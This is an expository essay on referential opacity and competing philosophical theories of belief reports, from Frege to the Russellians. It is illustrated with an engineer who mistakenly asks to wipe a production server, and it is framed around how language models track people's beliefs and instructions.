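# Referential opacity in how language models represent human beliefs and instructions

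## Why swapping names can make a true belief report false

Part of a sentence is referentially opaque if replacing a name or description there with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false. In most sentences, such a replacement leaves a true sentence true. The standard opaque cases are the clauses that follow "believes", "wants", "knows" and "fears". Philosophers call sentences with these clauses attitude reports, and have argued about them since Gottlob Frege raised the puzzle in 1892. The argument now has practical importance because people give language models instructions, and an instruction names things in the way its author thinks of them.

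Suppose Dana, an engineer who looks after a company's servers, believes that the server called atlas is a retired test machine and wants it wiped. In fact, atlas is the production database, the live one that the company's customers depend on. The retired test machine is another server, called boreas. Dana knows that the company has a production database, but she thinks it is running safely somewhere else.

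Dana says she wants atlas wiped, but she doesn't know that atlas is the production database. "Dana wants atlas wiped" is true. "Dana wants the production database wiped" mentions the same machine but misdescribes her. Anyone who heard only the second sentence would think she was a saboteur, and she would sincerely deny wanting any such thing. "Atlas" and "the production database" are co-referring terms, which means they pick out the same thing. The substitution test is to replace one co-referring term with the other and check whether the truth of the sentence could change. "Atlas has a faulty fan" passes the test, because if atlas has a faulty fan, so does the production database. The report about what Dana wants fails it, because the replacement makes a true sentence false.

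### The rule that breaks down, and Frege's repair

The rule at stake is one of the safest in logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* writes it as a schema: from t₁ = t₂ and φ(t₁), infer φ(t₂). Here t₁ and t₂ are two terms, "=" means "is the same thing as", and φ( ) is the rest of the sentence, with a gap where the term goes. Istanbul is Constantinople; Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia; so Constantinople does too. Behind the rule stands the principle that if x and y are one object, then x and y have the same properties. Applied to Dana, the rule yields this:

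- Atlas is the production database.
- Dana believes that atlas is retired.
- So Dana believes that the production database is retired.

Both premises are true and the conclusion looks false. Dana does not know the first premise, which explains why she does not draw the conclusion herself. But the argument does not depend on her knowing it, so her ignorance cannot explain how a valid rule leads from two truths to a falsehood. The encyclopedia gives a further example, which also works for the servers. Dana surely realises that atlas is atlas. If the second "atlas" is replaced with "the production database", the rule implies that Dana realises that atlas is the production database, which she has not realised.

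Dana's rationality is another reason to blame the swap. She believes that the production database is not retired. If the conclusion above were true, she would also believe that the production database is retired. Yet she has made no error of logic, and she could not discover the mistake by reasoning carefully from what she already believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* makes the same argument about Lois Lane, who admires Superman and does not realise that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman.

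Frege asked why someone who knows no astronomy learns something on hearing that the morning star is the evening star, but nothing on hearing that the morning star is the morning star. In both cases, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* observes, the speaker has said only that Venus is identical with itself. Frege concluded that a name has both a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, which contains the way the name presents that thing. Philosophers call such a way of thinking of a thing a mode of presentation. The two names of Venus have the same reference but different senses.

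Frege proposed that a name in the clause after "believes" refers to its ordinary sense instead of its ordinary reference. In "Dana believes that atlas is retired", the word "atlas" refers to a way of thinking of the machine, and "the production database" in the same position would refer to a different way of thinking of it. Since the two terms don't co-refer there, the substitution rule doesn't apply, and the example doesn't show that it fails. Frege's account preserves the rule, but it requires that a word's reference depend on where the word appears.

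Frege's view that a name shifts its reference inside a belief clause has trouble with ordinary sentences such as "Atlas is running, and Dana believes that it is retired". The pronoun "it" is inside the belief clause, yet it seems to take its reference from "Atlas" outside the clause, where the name stands for a machine and not for anyone's way of thinking of it. Followers of Frege have replies, and rival accounts of belief reports since the 1960s differ largely over how to keep his insight without the shift.

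### Russell on descriptions and scope

Bertrand Russell thought the distinction between sense and reference was confused, and he looked for the source of the problem in the grammar of "the". In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) starts from the example of King George IV, who wished to know whether Scott was the author of the novel *Waverley*. Scott was its author, so substituting "Scott" for "the author of *Waverley*" produces the report that the king wished to know whether Scott was Scott. Russell doubted that the king wished to know this.

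His solution is to deny that "the author of *Waverley*" works like a name. "The author of *Waverley* was a man" means that exactly one thing wrote *Waverley* and that this thing was a man. The rewritten sentence no longer contains the phrase "the author of *Waverley*", so there is nothing in it for "Scott" to replace.

One consequence of Russell's analysis has outlasted the theory itself: a report containing a description can have two meanings, depending on where the description is unpacked. If it is unpacked inside the clause about the king's wish, the report means that the king wanted to learn whether exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and that person was Scott. If it is unpacked outside that clause, the report means that exactly one person wrote *Waverley*, and the king wanted to learn about that person whether he was Scott. Russell says the second reading could be true if the king had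 seen Scott at a distance and asked "Is that Scott?", with no thought of novels. He called the description's occurrence "secondary" in the first reading and "primary" in the second. Logicians now say that the description has narrow scope in the first and wide scope in the second, where an expression's scope is the part of the sentence it governs.

Russell illustrates this with a joke. A guest, on first seeing a yacht, tells its touchy owner, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is." The owner replies, "No, my yacht is not larger than it is." The guest meant that the size he had expected was greater than the yacht's actual size. The owner treated the whole comparison as part of what the guest had believed, as if the guest had thought the yacht was larger than itself.

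Scope solves the problem for descriptions, but names are harder because a name like "atlas" contains no description to unpack. Russell treated some names, such as "Apollo", as short for descriptions like "the sun-god". The scope solution works for Dana's server only if "atlas" is also short for a description.

### Extension and intension

Frege's two sides of a term have had many labels. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* traces them from "comprehension" and "denotation" in the Port-Royal Logic, through John Stuart Mill, to "intension" and "extension", the pair on which Rudolf Carnap settled. The extension of an expression is what it picks out. Its intension is, roughly, the meaning by which it does so. Carnap, in *Meaning and Necessity*, fixed both for each kind of expression:

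| Expression | Extension | Intension |
|---|---|---|
| A name or description ("atlas") | the individual thing | an individual concept |
| A predicate ("is retired") | the class of things to which it applies | the property it expresses |
| A sentence ("atlas is retired") | its truth or falsity | the proposition it expresses |

On Carnap's definition, two expressions have the same intension when the rules of the language alone guarantee that they have the same extension. No such rule links "atlas" with "the production database", which have the same extension only because somebody installed the database on that machine.

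A context is extensional if swapping terms with the same extension never changes the truth of the whole sentence. The context "It is a contingent fact that ..." is not extensional. Suppose the solar system has nine planets but might have had more. Then "It is a contingent fact that the number of planets is nine" is true, but replacing "the number of planets" with "three squared" makes it false, even though both terms refer to nine. Carnap reserved the word "intensional" for non-extensional contexts like this one, in which swapping terms with the same intension never changes the truth of the whole.

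A true belief report can become false when one expression is swapped for another with the same extension, or even the same intension. Carnap classed "John believes that it is raining now" as neither extensional nor intensional. An engineer who has never multiplied 17 by 23 may believe that 391 servers are online without believing that 17 times 23 servers are online, even though 17 times 23 is necessarily 391. Many writers use "intensional" more loosely than Carnap, for any context in which having the same extension is not enough. Belief reports are more fine-grained than contexts that are intensional in Carnap's sense, and philosophers now call them hyperintensional.

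### Quine's definition and the case of Ortcutt

The word "opaque" comes from Willard Van Orman Quine, who used it as a rough opposite of Russell's term "transparent". Quine (1953), in *From a Logical Point of View*, defines it using the substitution test. A name occurs "purely referentially" in a sentence if the sentence's truth depends only on the thing named and not on the form of the name. A context is referentially opaque if a name that occurs referentially in a sentence can stop doing so when the sentence is placed in that context. Quotation marks are the clearest example. Cicero and Tully are the same man, but replacing "Cicero" with "Tully" in the sentence "'Cicero' has six letters" makes it false.

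In one of Quine's examples, a man called Philip believes that Tegucigalpa is in Nicaragua. Tegucigalpa is the capital of Honduras, but Philip does not believe that the capital of Honduras is in Nicaragua. Philip is also unaware that Tully denounced the conspirator Catiline, though he knows that Cicero, the same man, did. Quine counts "knows that", "says that", "doubts that" and "is surprised that" as opaque too. He contrasts them with "Crassus heard Tully denounce Catiline", which describes a relation between three people that holds whatever anyone calls them.

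Three years later Quine turned to what opacity does to the word "someone". Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, notes that "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean two very different things:

- Ralph believes that ∃x (x is a spy)
- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The symbol ∃x means "there is at least one thing, call it x, such that". In the upper formula it stands inside the belief, so the formula means that Ralph believes there are spies, as most people do. In the lower formula it stands outside the belief, and the x inside the belief refers back to it, so the formula means that there is a particular person whom Ralph suspects. Quine called the first sense notional and the second relational, and he found the same contrast in wanting. A man who wants a sloop may want a particular one, or he may want only what Quine calls "relief from slooplessness", which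 any sloop would provide.

The relational form causes trouble when someone has conflicting beliefs about one person whom he takes to be two. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and believes that this man is a spy. He also knows vaguely of a gray-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and believes that this man is not a spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we say that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, we attribute to Ralph a belief that he sincerely denies, since he will readily say "Bernard J. Ortcutt is no spy". If we say instead that Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy and does not believe that the man at the beach is, the two reports are compatible only because we cannot swap one description for the other inside the belief clauses, and neither report, taken whole, is about Ortcutt.

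The sealing-off leaves the lower formula without a clear meaning. As Michael Nelson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* (2019), "x is a spy" is true or false of a man whatever name he goes by. "Ralph believes that x is a spy" seems to be true of Ortcutt under one name and false of him under another, but x doesn't specify which name to use. Quine concluded that the formula was nonsense, though he still wanted to be able to say that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

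Quine's solution was to recognise a second construction for belief reports. The ordinary construction relates a believer to a proposition, and every term inside the proposition is opaque. The second relates a believer, an attribute and a thing. In "Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt", the name "Ortcutt" is outside the opaque part, so replacing it with another name for the same man cannot make a true report false. In the story, "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" is false, but "Ralph believes spyhood of Ortcutt" and "Ralph believes non-spyhood of Ortcutt" are both true. Ralph has not contradicted himself, because that would require him to believe of Ortcutt the single attribute of being both a spy and not a spy, and Quine does not allow that belief to be inferred from the other two.

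Quine disliked the attributes and propositions this required, calling them "creatures of darkness", and considered replacing them with sentences that a believer "believes-true". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a Czech speaker who has never heard of English can believe that Superman can fly without having any belief about an English sentence.

### De dicto and de re

The usual names for the contrast are now Latin. On the de dicto reading of a report, a description inside it belongs to the believer's own way of thinking. On the de re reading, the report is about a particular thing, however the believer would describe it. "Dana believes that the production database is retired" has both readings. Let P(x) mean "x is a production database of the company" and R(x) mean "x is retired":

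- De dicto: Dana believes that ∃x (P(x) ∧ ∀y (P(y) → y = x) ∧ R(x))
- De re: ∃x (P(x) ∧ ∀y (P(y) → y = x) ∧ Dana believes that R(x))

The sign ∧ means "and", ∀y means "for everything, call it y", and → means "if ... then". The middle part, which says that any production database is identical with x, does the work of "the". It rules out a second one. The de dicto line credits Dana with the thought that the company has exactly one production database and that it is retired, and this is false. The de re line says that the company has exactly one production database and that Dana believes of that machine that it is retired. This is true, because the machine is atlas. (Quine would have insisted on rewriting the second line with his three-part construction; most later logicians write it as it stands.)

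So a colleague who exclaims that Dana thinks the production database is retired may be speaking the truth, if "the production database" is the colleague's own description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes de re reports, where the reporter picks the description and the believer's refusal to accept it does not count against the report, from de dicto reports, where such a refusal does count. Dana's instruction to wipe atlas has the same two readings, but it is more complicated because a want can also rest on a purpose.

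The two readings can differ even when the description fits somebody. In Nelson's example, Sally has worked out on general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill. Sally believes that the person at Disneyland is happy, but it seems wrong to conclude that she believes anything about Bill, whom she may never have heard of.

### What opacity is not

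A belief report can be opaque even when the person believes nothing false, so the false belief in Dana's case is not the cause of the opacity. Philip can be unaware that Tully and Cicero are the same man without believing anything false about Roman history. Likewise, if Dana correctly believes that atlas stands in the third rack, it is still wrong to say de dicto that she believes the production database stands there. Conversely, someone who knows that atlas is the production database may have a false belief about how much memory it has, and swapping the two terms in a report of that belief leaves the report true.

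"Dana knows that atlas is retired" is false because atlas is not retired, and nobody can know something untrue. Linguists call verbs like "know" factive, meaning that the whole clause after the verb must be true for the report to be true. Factivity is independent of opacity, which concerns whether the report can change from true to false when one term in the clause is replaced with another term for the same thing. "Knows" is factive and opaque, and "believes" is opaque but not factive. Quine's sentence about Crassus implies that Tully did denounce Catiline, but it stays true when another name for Tully is substituted. A person who rejects "Dana knows that atlas is retired" has therefore shown a grasp of factivity but not yet of opacity.

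Ordinary ambiguity can also make substitution appear to fail. Suppose the company had two servers called atlas, one in Dublin and one in Oslo. An argument that used "atlas" for the Dublin machine in one line and the Oslo machine in the next would fail, but only because the word changed its reference. The substitution rule requires each term to keep one reference throughout. Fuller labels, such as "atlas-dublin", fix that problem but don't help in Dana's case, where "atlas" has referred to one machine all along. She could have memorized its serial number and still not know that the machine with that number is the production database.

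These distinctions matter for judging any system, human or artificial, that tracks what people believe. Imagine a program that holds one record for each machine. The record for atlas has a field for its actual status, "production database", and a field for what Dana thinks it is, "retired test machine". The program can correctly report both what atlas is and what Dana takes it to be, so it keeps her false belief separate from the facts. But if someone asks whether Dana would agree that the production database is retired, the program finds that atlas is the production database, reads Dana's field and answers yes. Dana would say no, because she doesn't know that atlas is the production database.

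The program goes wrong because it records Dana's beliefs by machine, when they depend on how the machine is described. An accurate record of her beliefs needs two entries for the one server: "atlas", which she thinks is retired, and "the production database", which she thinks is running. A program with only those two entries would predict her answers well, but it couldn't tell that her plan for atlas puts the production database at risk. For that, it would also need a note, kept separate from her beliefs, that both entries refer to the same machine.

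## Competing accounts of belief reports since 1962

A record with separate entries for "atlas" and "the production database" is enough to predict what Dana will say, but not to determine whether a particular report of her beliefs is true. Philosophers disagree about when such reports are true, especially when one name is swapped for another name for the same thing. Anyone who writes a test of opacity has to mark one answer as correct, and can side with one philosophical theory without noticing.

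The disagreement is easiest to see if the server has a second name. Suppose the engineers who installed atlas called it titan, and "titan" still appears on a list of machines that must never go down. Dana has read the list and believes that titan is not retired, but it has never occurred to her that titan and atlas are the same machine.

### Belief as a set of possible worlds

Much formal work on belief reports starts from an idea in Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). A possible world is a complete way that things could be. A person's beliefs rule out some worlds and leave others open, and the person believes whatever holds in all the worlds left open. Let B(w) be the set of worlds compatible with everything Dana believes in world w. Then:

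- "Dana believes that p" is true in w if and only if p is true in every world in B(w).

Three possible worlds are enough to make a substitution fail. The company has three servers, a, b and c. In the actual world, w₀, the production database is server a, which is called atlas. Dana thinks the database is one of the other two servers but has no opinion about which. So B(w₀), the set of worlds compatible with what Dana believes in w₀, contains w₁, where the database is b, and w₂, where it is c.

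| | w₀ (actual) | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "atlas" picks out | a | a | a |
| "the production database" picks out | a | b | c |
| the retired machines are | b | a | a and b |

B(w₀) does not contain w₀ itself, because Dana is wrong about atlas. "Dana believes that atlas is retired" is true because atlas is machine a in both w₁ and w₂, and a is retired in both. In w₁, however, the production database is machine b, which is not retired there, and one such world is enough to make "Dana believes that the production database is retired" false. The two terms pick out the same machine in w₀, but the truth of the reports depends on w₁ and w₂, and in w₁ the terms pick out different machines.

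On the de dicto reading just given, we look up the description separately in each of Dana's worlds. On the de re reading, we look it up once, in w₀, and check whether the machine we find there is retired in w₁ and w₂. That machine is a, which is retired in both, so the report is true on this reading.

### Why the model does not help with names

In lectures given in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that a proper name is a rigid designator, meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Jupiter. When we say that Jupiter might never have formed, we are talking about that very planet, even though we are describing a world that doesn't contain it. If Kripke is right, the table's row for "titan" reads a, a, a, exactly like the row for "atlas". Replacing one name with the other then can't change the truth of any sentence in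 the model, and "Dana believes that titan is retired" is true, which leaves Frege's puzzle about names unsolved.

A worse problem arises because Dana believes that atlas is retired and that titan is not. A world that fits both beliefs would be one in which machine a is both retired and not retired. No such world exists, so B(w₀) is empty. Every proposition is true in every member of an empty set, so on this theory Dana believes everything, including that the company has no servers. A University of Notre Dame handout, *possible world semantics*, concludes that since nobody believes every proposition, the theory implies that nobody believes anything that could not be true.

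Hintikka did not treat names as rigid. He let a name pick out different things in different belief worlds, so "titan" could pick out b in w₁, and the substitution would fail as it does for descriptions. But if atlas could not have been a different machine from titan, w₁ is only a way things might be for all Dana can tell, not a way they could have been, and the theory then needs an account of what such "worlds" are. Robert Stalnaker kept genuine possible worlds and changed what some reports are about. He proposed that a report such as "Dana believes that titan is not retired" can relate Dana to a proposition about words, namely that the sentence "titan is not retired" is true. In some genuine worlds that sentence is true and atlas is retired, because "titan" names some other machine there. The proposal fits Dana, who has read the name on a list. It fits less well when the believer has never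 met the words in the report, as with the Czech speaker who believes that Superman can fly.

Mathematical beliefs pose a further difficulty for this theory. It holds that two sentences express the same proposition if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds, and every mathematical truth is true in all of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it follows that anyone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 also believes that arithmetic is incomplete, a theorem that most five-year-olds cannot entertain.

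### Beliefs about a particular thing

Following one machine from world to world assumes that Dana's belief is about that machine. In *Quantifying In* (1968), David Kaplan asked what makes a belief be about a particular thing. He was answering Quine's puzzle about Ralph, who suspects Ortcutt under one description and trusts him under another. Kaplan began with a belief that is about nobody in particular. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. He can then infer that the shortest spy is a spy, but this doesn't give him a belief about a particular person, because he still has no information for the FBI.

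Kaplan's remedy was to require more of a name or description than that it fit. An expression n represents a thing x to Ralph only if it meets three conditions:

- n refers to x.
- x itself played a suitable part in how Ralph came to have n, for instance because he saw x or heard about x from someone who had.
- n is vivid, meaning that it brings together enough of Ralph's information and impressions for x to be a distinct character in his picture of the world.

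Kaplan gave a sense to the formula that Quine had thought meaningless. On his account, Ralph believes of x that it is a spy if and only if some expression n represents x to Ralph and Ralph believes "n is a spy". To represent x to Ralph, n must denote x, x must have played a part in how Ralph acquired n, and n must be vivid to him. "The shortest spy" fails the second of these conditions and probably the third. "The man in the brown hat" meets all three, so Ralph has a belief about Ortcutt. Ralph can also believe of Ortcutt that he is not a spy, because a different expression that represents Ortcutt to him can make that report true.

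Kaplan's analysis also shows that "does not believe" is ambiguous. It can mean that there is no n representing Ortcutt under which Ralph believes him a spy, which is false, or that there is some such n under which Ralph does not believe it, which is true. To distinguish the two, Kaplan said in the second case that Ralph withholds the belief. The question "Does Dana fail to believe, of the production database, that it is retired?" has the same ambiguity. She has logged in to atlas many times, so "atlas" meets the conditions, and she does believe it of that machine. Kaplan left vague whether vividness is a matter of degree and how much is enough, so the boundary cases have no agreed answer.

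### Fodor's third reading

The two readings in the model tie together two questions that a speaker can answer separately. One is whether the attitude is about a particular thing. The other is whose description appears in the report. The linguist Janet Dean Fodor (1970), in *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts*, pulled them apart. A standard example since then is "Mary wants to buy a hat just like mine". Let w range over the worlds in which Mary gets what she wants:

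- De re: there is an x that in w₀ is a hat just like mine, and in every w Mary buys x.
- De dicto: in every w there is an x that in w is a hat just like mine, and Mary buys x.
- Third reading: in every w there is an x that in w₀ is a hat just like mine, and Mary buys x.

Suppose Mary has chosen a hat model from a catalogue and will take any hat of that model. My hat is the same model, but she has never seen it. The de re reading of "Mary wants to buy a hat just like mine" is false because she has no particular hat in mind, and the de dicto reading is false because she isn't thinking of me or my hat. The sentence still describes her correctly, and the third reading explains why.

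On that reading, the phrase "just like mine" passes the substitution test because we apply it in the actual world, so any phrase that fits the same actual hats can replace it. We therefore can't infer that a description is the wanter's own merely because she has no particular thing in mind. Fodor argued more generally that linguists had underestimated how systematically ambiguous opaque constructions are. She also recognised a fourth combination, in which Mary wants a particular hat and the description is in Mary's own terms, but many later linguists have doubted this reading.

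### Kripke's puzzles

The case for saying that names resist substitution depends on inferring what people believe from what they assent to, a step that usually goes unstated. When Dana assents to "atlas is retired" and rejects "titan is retired", we conclude that she believes the first and not the second. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) stated this step as a disquotational principle: if a normal English speaker, on reflection, sincerely assents to "p", then the speaker believes that p. A stronger version adds that a speaker who is not reticent and does not assent to "p" does not believe that p. Kripke also stated a principle of translation, that a correct translation of a true sentence is true. These principles look harmless, but he derived a contradiction from them without substituting any name for another in a belief report.

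Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He has heard of a distant city called Londres and sincerely says "Londres est jolie". It follows by disquotation in French and then translation that he believes that London is pretty. Later he moves to a shabby part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating it into French. He sincerely says "London is not pretty". It follows by disquotation in English that he believes that London is not pretty. He thinks London and Londres are two different cities and has not withdrawn what he said in French.

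Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke works through the options:

- To deny that he believes it, we must say either that he never did, though he was just like every other Frenchman who says "Londres est jolie", or that he has changed his mind, which he has not.
- To deny that he believes London is not pretty, we must say that his French past cancels a belief we would readily ascribe to any of his neighbours. If a shock then wiped out his memory of French, it would give him a new belief.
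- To deny both is to take on the difficulties of each denial.
- To affirm both is to convict him of contradicting himself. He may be a leading logician, and logic alone could not show him his mistake.

In a variant of the case, Pierre has said in French only that if New York is pretty, so is London. He then seems to believe both this conditional and that London is not pretty, which together entail that New York is not pretty. But drawing that conclusion would be a fallacy, since for all he knows the two premises are about different cities.

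A Fregean would say that Pierre associates different properties with "Londres" and "London". Kripke replies that the properties could be the same. Pierre may have learned in French that Londres is the capital of Angleterre and contains le Palais de Buckingham, and in English that London is the capital of England and contains Buckingham Palace, while believing that these are two different countries and two different palaces.

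The puzzle can also arise without translation. Peter learns the name "Paderewski" as that of a famous pianist and assents to "Paderewski had musical talent". Later he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, who was in fact the same man. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, so he supposes that there were two men and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent". Because the case involves only one name, a rule against swapping names does not prevent the puzzle.

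Kripke concluded that we cannot yet say whether co-referring names can be substituted for each other in belief reports. The usual argument that they cannot relies on principles that produce absurdities by themselves. He compared it to refuting a hypothesis in topology using a contradictory assumption about sets. The same principles can also be used to "prove" that substitution preserves truth. Hebrew has two names for Germany, and translators render both as "Germany". A translator can take a true Hebrew sentence containing one name, translate it into English, and translate it back using the other name. The translation principle implies that the resulting Hebrew sentence is also true.

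Kripke finds the same difficulty with words for natural kinds. Someone can learn "furze" and "gorse", two words for one shrub, on separate occasions, and accept a sentence containing one while doubting the same sentence with the other. He treats descriptions differently, agreeing that someone can believe that the number of planets is even without believing that the square of three is even (he was counting nine planets). He thinks this is enough to make belief reports referentially opaque. Many philosophers think he gave up on names too early, since Peter's state of mind is easy to describe in other words. Kripke anticipated this objection and replied that such a description doesn't answer whether Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent, which is exactly the kind of question used in a yes-or-no test.

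### Unspoken reference to a way of thinking

Mark Crimmins and John Perry (1989) proposed that the question is incomplete. A belief report, on their account, mentions a believer and a proposition aloud, and also refers silently to a way in which the believer thinks of the things involved. They called the silent element an unarticulated constituent. "It's raining" gives the flavour of the idea, since a speaker who says it usually means that it is raining here, though no word in the sentence stands for the place. For Dana:

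- "Dana believes that atlas is retired" means that she believes, by way of her atlas-notion, that a is retired.
- "Dana believes that titan is retired" typically means that she believes, by way of her titan-notion, that a is retired.

The proposition is the same, but the notions differ, so the first report can be true and the second false. Both names keep their usual reference, which avoids the trouble Frege's account has with pronouns. The account also allows for conversations in which substituting one name for the other keeps the report true. For example, two technicians know that both names refer to the machine beside them. One asks why Dana has scheduled it for wiping, and the other answers, "She thinks titan is retired." Neither technician cares which name Dana would use, and the answer sounds true.

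A similar account applies to Peter. Someone asked "Does he believe that Paderewski had musical talent?" can sensibly ask whether the question concerns Paderewski the pianist or Paderewski the statesman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this reply on the grounds that the name, although it has one bearer, can stand for either of two ways of thinking of him. Kit Fine (2007) reaches a related result without positing such ways of thinking. He accepts each report about Peter separately but rejects their conjunction, because someone who uses "Paderewski" twice in one report presents the two uses as plainly about the same man, and Peter does not connect them in that way.

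Critics object that if a sentence can express something that corresponds to none of its words, it is hard to limit what it can express. In a suitable setting, someone could use "2 + 2 = 4" to tell a friend that they are going to the shops, but the sentence does not mean that. Mark Richard (1990) tried to meet this objection by locating the context-dependence in the verb "believes", whose meaning varies with the standards in force for matching the reporter's words to the believer's thoughts. His account can give the wrong result when the reporter is confused. If Lois describes the beliefs of Superman and of Clark Kent in one conversation, thinking that they are two people, she may set different standards for each. Both standards then apply to the same man, and no thought can satisfy both, so everything she says about Superman's beliefs on the subject counts as false, although some of it is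 surely true.

### Finer-grained content

Another response to the problems with possible worlds is to make propositions more detailed. In the most common version, a proposition has parts arranged roughly like the words of a sentence. The proposition that 2 + 2 = 4 contains numbers and addition, while the incompleteness theorem has other parts, so a child can believe one without the other. This handles the mathematical cases, but it doesn't help with names if a name contributes only the thing it refers to, because "atlas is retired" and "titan is retired" then both express ⟨a, being retired⟩. To prevent substituting one name for the other, a theory has to add something else to the content.

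Richard Larson and Peter Ludlow (1993) included the words themselves in the object of belief, which they took to be a grammatical tree that pairs each expression with its reference. One tree therefore contains ⟨"atlas", a⟩ and the other contains ⟨"titan", a⟩. Scott Soames objected that this makes too many distinctions. "Lois cree que Superman es fuerte" is a faithful Spanish translation of "Lois believes that Superman is strong", and ought to be true if the English is, yet its tree contains different words. Larson and Ludlow could relax the matching so that translations count as equivalent, but they would then have to explain why two names for one man do not. The trees also fail to distinguish Peter's two beliefs, since both contain "Paderewski".

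In 1968, Donald Davidson analysed a report of speech as two sentences, and his followers extended the analysis to belief. On their account, "Dana believes that Atlas is retired" becomes "Dana believes that. Atlas is retired." The word "that" refers to the speaker's next utterance. Since that utterance is different each time someone makes the report, the report does not strictly entail itself when repeated. Ian Rumfitt proposed fixing this by making "that" refer to a type of utterance rather than a particular one.

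*Guises and Perspectives* (Colomina-Alminana 2026) builds a logic on Héctor-Neri Castañeda's notion of a guise, a bundle of properties under which someone conceives of a thing. Each guise has a complete concept, which is everything that follows from its properties, and a set of propositions towards which it is directed. Two guises may share a complete concept but differ in those propositions, in which case substitution fails in the parts of the logic that deal with thought and holds elsewhere. The logic is designed to produce this failure, so it can make precise the judgement that swapping names can turn a true report false, but it cannot provide evidence for that judgement to someone who rejects it.

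### The view that substitution preserves truth

Nathan Salmon, Scott Soames and David Braun do reject it. They hold that a name contributes only the thing it names to a proposition, inside a belief clause as well as outside. Since atlas is titan, "Dana believes that titan is retired" is true. Dana and most people who hear the story would deny it, and on this view they are all wrong. The position is usually called Russellianism, after Russell's remark to Frege that Mont Blanc itself, with all its snowfields, is part of what we assert when we say how high it is.

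Besides fitting a simple theory of names, the view fits reports in which we seem to care about the person a belief is about and not about how the believer thinks of that person. If Bob says "Alice believes that I will solve the problem", his word "I" does not indicate how Alice thinks of him. "Many people believe that Bob will solve the problem" can be true even though each of them thinks of Bob differently. And if Bill says "I am happy" and Lois believes him, then Lois believes what Bill said, though she could not think it in the first person as he does.

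Richard (1983) argued more directly for the Russellian view with his phone-booth case. A woman is on the phone to a man. Through her window she sees a steamroller heading for an occupied phone booth, and she waves frantically at the man inside without realising that he is the one she is talking to. She would not accept "I believe that you are in danger" if she said it to him over the phone. He tells her that someone is waving at him and believes he is in danger, and she agrees, "The person waving at you believes that you are in danger." Her statement is true. Since she is the person waving, and "the person waving at you" stands outside the belief clause, where substitution is supposed to be safe, "I believe that you are in danger" is also true when she says it, though she would deny it. Richard later turned to the context-dependent account described above. Crimmins and Perry allowed an exception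 for reports about oneself, but one can build similar cases without the word "I".

Salmon explains how a rational person can be in Dana's position by giving belief a third term. Let g range over ways of grasping a proposition:

- A believes p if and only if ∃g (A grasps p by means of g ∧ BEL(A, p, g)).

Dana grasps the proposition ⟨a, being retired⟩ in one way when she reads "atlas is retired" and in another when she reads "titan is retired". She accepts it in the first way, which is enough for her to believe it. She also believes its negation, which she accepts in the second way. Holding both beliefs would be irrational only if she accepted both in the same way. When she refuses to assent to "titan is retired", she rejects the proposition in the second way, but it does not follow that she does not believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares that inference to concluding that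 Sally did not walk to school because she did not walk there naked.

Salmon and Soames must still explain why nearly everyone hears the report about titan as false. They appeal to the difference between what a sentence means and what a speaker conveys by uttering it. "John is sober today" is true of a man who never drinks, but it wrongly suggests that on other days he does. Likewise, "Dana believes that titan is retired" is true but wrongly suggests that she would accept the sentence "titan is retired". On their account, hearers mistake this false suggestion for a false statement. But hearers can normally work out suggestions of this kind. Anyone can see, on reflection, that the remark about John is literally true, while hardly anyone who knows Dana's story can see the report about titan that way without training in the philosophy of language.

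Braun (1998) defends the conclusion without relying on suggestion. He doubts that ordinary speakers use belief reports to convey how someone grasps a proposition. But even the plain sentences "atlas is retired" and "titan is retired" strike people differently, and this difference carries over to the reports that contain them. The two reports about Dana express the same proposition, but a reader can take it one way when reading the report with "atlas" and another way when reading the report with "titan", and so accept one report and reject the other. On this account, the reader makes the same kind of mistake about Dana that Dana makes about the server.

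Stephen Schiffer's objection targets that parallel. Dana's contradictory beliefs are excusable because she does not know that her two ways of thinking concern one machine. Readers of the story do know this, yet they still believe that Dana believes atlas is retired and that she does not believe titan is retired. If Russellianism is true, they believe a proposition and its negation without the ignorance that excuses Dana. In *Illogical, but Rational* (2006), Braun grants the contradiction but denies that it makes them irrational, since even people who know an identity may take a proposition in two ways and fail to connect them. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the original explanation, which seemed plausible largely because ignorance of an identity is a familiar cause of confusion.

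The remaining objection is about predicting behaviour, which is largely why we ascribe beliefs. Someone told only that Dana believes titan is retired would expect her to approve a request to wipe titan, but she would refuse. Russellians answer that a prediction also needs the way in which she grasps the proposition, and that generalisations linking belief to action hold only when other things are equal. This defence seems adequate to me, but in making it Russellians concede that a true report is not enough to predict action. Russellians also face an oddity with comparisons. If Dana believes that titan is busier than atlas, then on their view she believes that atlas is busier than atlas. Salmon and Thomas McKay reply that this is different from believing that atlas is busier than itself, because being busier than atlas and being busier than oneself are different properties.

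### What counts as a correct answer

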